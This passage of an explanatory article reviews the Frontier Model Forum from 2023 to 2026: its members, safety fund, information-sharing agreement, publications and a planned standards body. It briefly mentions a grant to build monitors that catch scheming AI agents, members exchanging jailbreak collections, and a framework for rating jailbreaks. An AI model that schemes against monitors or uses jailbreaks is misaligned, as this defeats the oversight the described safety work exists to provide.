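Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum drew the opposite conclusion from Meta's absence, taking it as a sign that membership meant something. If Meta had joined without changing its approach, this commenter would have suspected that the group was just for appearances. Someone else replied that Meta did not appear to have been excluded. These readers were guessing at why Meta was missing, so its absence is weak evidence that membership meant something. A further comment expressed surprise that Microsoft was included, given its record on safety.

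In December 2023, five months before it entered the Forum, Meta joined IBM and more than 50 other organisations in launching the AI Alliance. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, presented it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies.

### Cooperation and antitrust law

Some critics also saw value in the Forum. Chowdhury told Marketplace that any attempt at a collaborative organisation was "a step in the right direction", and hoped the Forum would quickly admit civil society and governments. In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has 'almost zero' chance of achieving goals*, Litan still called it "nice" to have the new body, because all model makers and users faced the same difficult issues. Governments had not managed to cooperate even on climate change, where the solutions were known, so Litan thought it good that the companies could at least look for solutions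 to these issues.

Ee and O'Brien were more favourable. They thought that the Forum lent weight to the White House commitments and that White House support might ease worries over antitrust law. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on and sometimes what they may tell one another, so a cautious company might keep a safety finding to itself.

Suppose Anthropic found that an unreleased model could give real help with a cyberattack. An early warning would let Google check its own models for the same ability. But a warning detailed enough to be useful might also reveal how good Anthropic's next product was and roughly when it would go on sale. Companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard, for example by holding back a product or keeping prices up. Safety might require both companies to delay their releases until they had a fix, but agreeing to do so would increase the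 legal risk, because they would be withholding products from customers.

White House support could help the companies in an antitrust case, because they could show that the government had asked them to exchange this kind of information. But it was not a legal exemption, and in the United States, state governments and private parties can bring antitrust cases, not just federal agencies. The Forum could reduce the risk by limiting exchanges to safety findings and excluding prices, customers and launch dates. The founders did not mention antitrust in the joint text or set such limits, so the members still had to work out what they could safely tell one another.

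## What the Forum became: members, rules and work from October 2023 to December 2026

### A director and a research fund

On 25 October 2023, the founding companies named Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director. He had directed work on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He still led the Forum when he testified to Congress in June 2026.

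The same statement, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, introduced the AI Safety Fund, which had more than $10 million for researchers outside the companies. The money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The companies did not say how much they gave. They wanted the Fund to pay mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming methods.

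It mattered who chose the grantees, because they would be testing the donors' own products. The companies gave the job to the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, which took advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. In April 2024 Meridian began a first round of grants for researchers it had invited to apply, as described in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Fund paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed.

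The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, who were chosen from over 100 proposals and are listed in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

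Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund and awarded the second round of grants that November. This removed the separation that Meridian had provided between the grant decisions and the tested companies, which pay for and oversee the Forum. Still, there is no sign that the Forum has avoided awkward subjects. SecureBio, for instance, received a grant to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the results could easily embarrass a member.

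The Fund may also be nearly spent. The annual report gives its size as $12 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million after the two rounds and any administrative costs. The Forum plans to use the remainder for narrowly defined projects. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not among the listed donors.

### Members and terms of entry

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the date in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list. The Forum said at the time that both had to show that they were building towards or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development. It mentioned no condition about releasing model weights, the practice that had made Meta's absence so noticeable in 2023.

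The membership does not appear to have changed since. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) named the same six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum also released a framework for rating jailbreaks (techniques that get around a model's safeguards), with comments open until 21 December 2026. Executives from every member except Meta supplied supportive quotations for the release. That is very weak evidence of a rift, and the Forum's membership page still lists Meta.

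Inflection, which signed the White House commitments in 2023, never joined, and neither did xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum has not said whether any of them applied. Chinese companies would face a political obstacle, since Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, and that state-linked groups could then use the copies against the United States. Members also exchange working jailbreaks, which they would probably not want to share with those rivals.

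The founders had asked for a "strong commitment" to safety without saying what would count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page is more specific:

| Subject | What a member must now do |
|---|---|
| Capability | Show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale |
| Openness about risk | Publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them |
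| Safety reviews | Show that it assesses models throughout their life, through processes that may delay or suspend deployment |
| Research | Show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society |
| Contribution | Take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and fund its safety work for at least three years |

The word "or" in the capability requirement helps Microsoft, which in 2023 mostly deployed models that OpenAI had developed. Outsiders can check some of the new requirements, such as whether a company has published guidelines. The safety review requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because a company would pass with a process that could stop a release but never has. The page does not say what happens if a member stops meeting the criteria.

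The three-year funding requirement could deter a small developer. The Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year, which would average $500,000 per member if it all came from fees. Google can easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to.

The Forum also replaced its original definition of a frontier model, which no existing model could meet if the definition was taken literally. For membership purposes, it now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use a range of conventional performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

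The 12-month gap solves the main problem because a model now remains at the frontier until something at least as good has been in wide use for a year. This lets a company somewhat behind the leaders join. In July 2023, GPT-4 would have had to beat only models in wide use since July 2022 or earlier, which it did easily. An equally capable model released six months after GPT-4 would also have qualified. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more of those who could contribute to its work.

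The definition is still somewhat vague, because the Forum does not say which tests count or how many a model must lead on. It is unclear, for example, whether a model that leads in programming but trails in biology would qualify. But the definition's reference to high-risk capabilities does take some account of danger, as Anderljung and colleagues had wanted. A model with ordinary scores could qualify if it were unusually capable in virology.

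### What the members tell one another

In October 2023 the companies said they were developing a process for disclosing dangerous discoveries to one another. All six members signed an agreement in March 2025, after about a year in which the Forum worked out its scope with their experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

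- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a dangerous ability has an established way to warn the others but no duty to do so.

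In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. This is good evidence that the agreement works at all but little evidence of how well, since the Forum did not report how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or whether any warning changed a release.

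The Forum said its legal arrangements protected trade secrets and kept members within antitrust law. But four months later Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, so the White House's endorsement in 2023 had evidently not settled the question.

The Forum is well behind on the founders' promise of channels that included governments and other "relevant stakeholders". As of February 2026, it intended to try sharing with other frontier AI companies first and to build further channels, including with governments, "as needed". Meserole testified that many developers already had voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models. He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new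 ones. He had said he would not advocate specific policy measures, and this advice was fairly general, but it also favoured the Forum's own system.

Even a perfect exchange of information among companies would leave the public uninformed. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warned that confusing them could produce systems too narrow for meaningful oversight. The distinction is useful because a competitor that learns of a dangerous failure can protect its own models but has no duty to investigate the company responsible.

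### Papers and a narrower subject

The companies had promised work on best practices within a year. By the first anniversary, the Forum had published only two issue briefs, one defining red-teaming and one on measuring the computation used in training. Its first general paper on good practice in safety evaluations came out five days later. It then published faster, and by the end of July 2026 it listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports.

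The technical reports cover frontier AI frameworks, in which a company names the severe risks it is worried about and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The company then tests whether its models have reached those levels. Every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

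This is probably the closest the members have come to a shared standard. The Forum's influence is harder to judge, because the frameworks also follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of voluntary pledges. The members might have written the frameworks without the Forum.

The Forum's work has narrowed. In October 2023, Meserole's responsibilities still included the founders' objective of using AI to address society's biggest problems. The Forum has since dropped that objective and concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Applicants must support research on AI's effects on society, but none of the Forum's listed briefs or reports has a title about bias, privacy or employment. The Forum leaves the present harms Bender raised almost entirely to others.

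The jailbreak framework is an example of the Forum's narrower work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A prompt that anyone can paste in to get working attack code should rate far above a difficult technique that produces only a textbook explanation. Developers could then fix the worst problems first. The Forum calls the framework preliminary and still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The executives who praised it did not promise that their companies would use it.

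### The promises of July 2023, checked

The clearest failure is the missing advisory board, which was supposed to bring in other perspectives. The companies promised it "over the coming months" in July 2023 and again that October. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's mission page still said that a global advisory board would inform its work, but the current version mentions only the operating board. The annual report lists six people on the operating board, one from each member company, and most hold policy or public affairs posts.

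The public library of evaluations and benchmarks does not appear among the Forum's publications either, though it was meant to be an early priority. The Forum has mostly published papers about testing, but its Fund helped pay for tests, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but as of the annual report they were unreleased, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

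That is a good reason for caution, and in March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting results from biological safety tests into those that can be made public, those that only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay inside the company. But the need for caution does not explain why there is no library for less sensitive tests, such as whether a model stays reliable when given misleading inputs.

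| Promise in July 2023 | Position by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and share best practices | Regular papers, mostly after the first year | Kept |
| Coordinate research in six fields | Grants, mainly for evaluations and red-teaming; no second-round project title mentions interpretability | Changed |
| Work on independent research access | No shared scheme for access to members' models | Not found |
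| Publish a library of evaluations and benchmarks | Papers about testing, and some tests with restricted access | Not found |
| Share information among companies, governments and others | An agreement among the six members only | Changed |
| Create an advisory board | No longer mentioned | Not found |
| Arrange an executive board and funding | An operating board of members' representatives, and membership fees | Kept |
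| Consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design | No published account of a consultation | Not found |
| Support uses of AI for society's greatest challenges | No longer one of the mandates | Changed |
| Support government and international initiatives | Membership of a US government consortium, comments to US agencies and an event at the 2025 Paris AI summit | Changed |

The companies came closest to keeping the promises they could carry out among themselves, and they dropped or changed most of those that would have given outsiders advice, access or test materials.

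### A second body for standards

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with two of the Forum's other founders, Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which credited the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

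The Authority would do several things that the Forum does not. It would set standards for testing models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李 of The Information's reporting. The planners had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, which could duplicate CAISI's work.

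The Authority is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA has power because most firms that deal in securities with the public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The three AI companies had originally wanted federal oversight too. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 also reported public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Without compulsory membership or a supervisor, the Authority would have FINRA's tasks but lack much of its power to make firms obey. The companies had not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

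The reported planners do not include Microsoft, the Forum's other founder, or Amazon. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of openly released models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would have little say in the standards and that the Authority would become a barrier to entry. Griffin had made a similar complaint about the large companies' efforts in 2023.

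Self-regulation also drew wider criticism. Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI, and Stan named Nick Clegg as another critic. As Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg had welcomed the company's entry into the Forum in 2024. Someone who had worked on Forum matters was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

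IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asked who would choose the watchdogs. This is a serious problem for the certification plan, because a body run by the developers would decide which auditors were fit to examine them. An outside majority on its board might help. The planners had considered prominent outsiders for senior posts, including Arati Prabhakar, who had invited the companies' chief executives to the White House in 2023. They had not yet approached everyone on their list. As of early December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch.

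Also in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board-level committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
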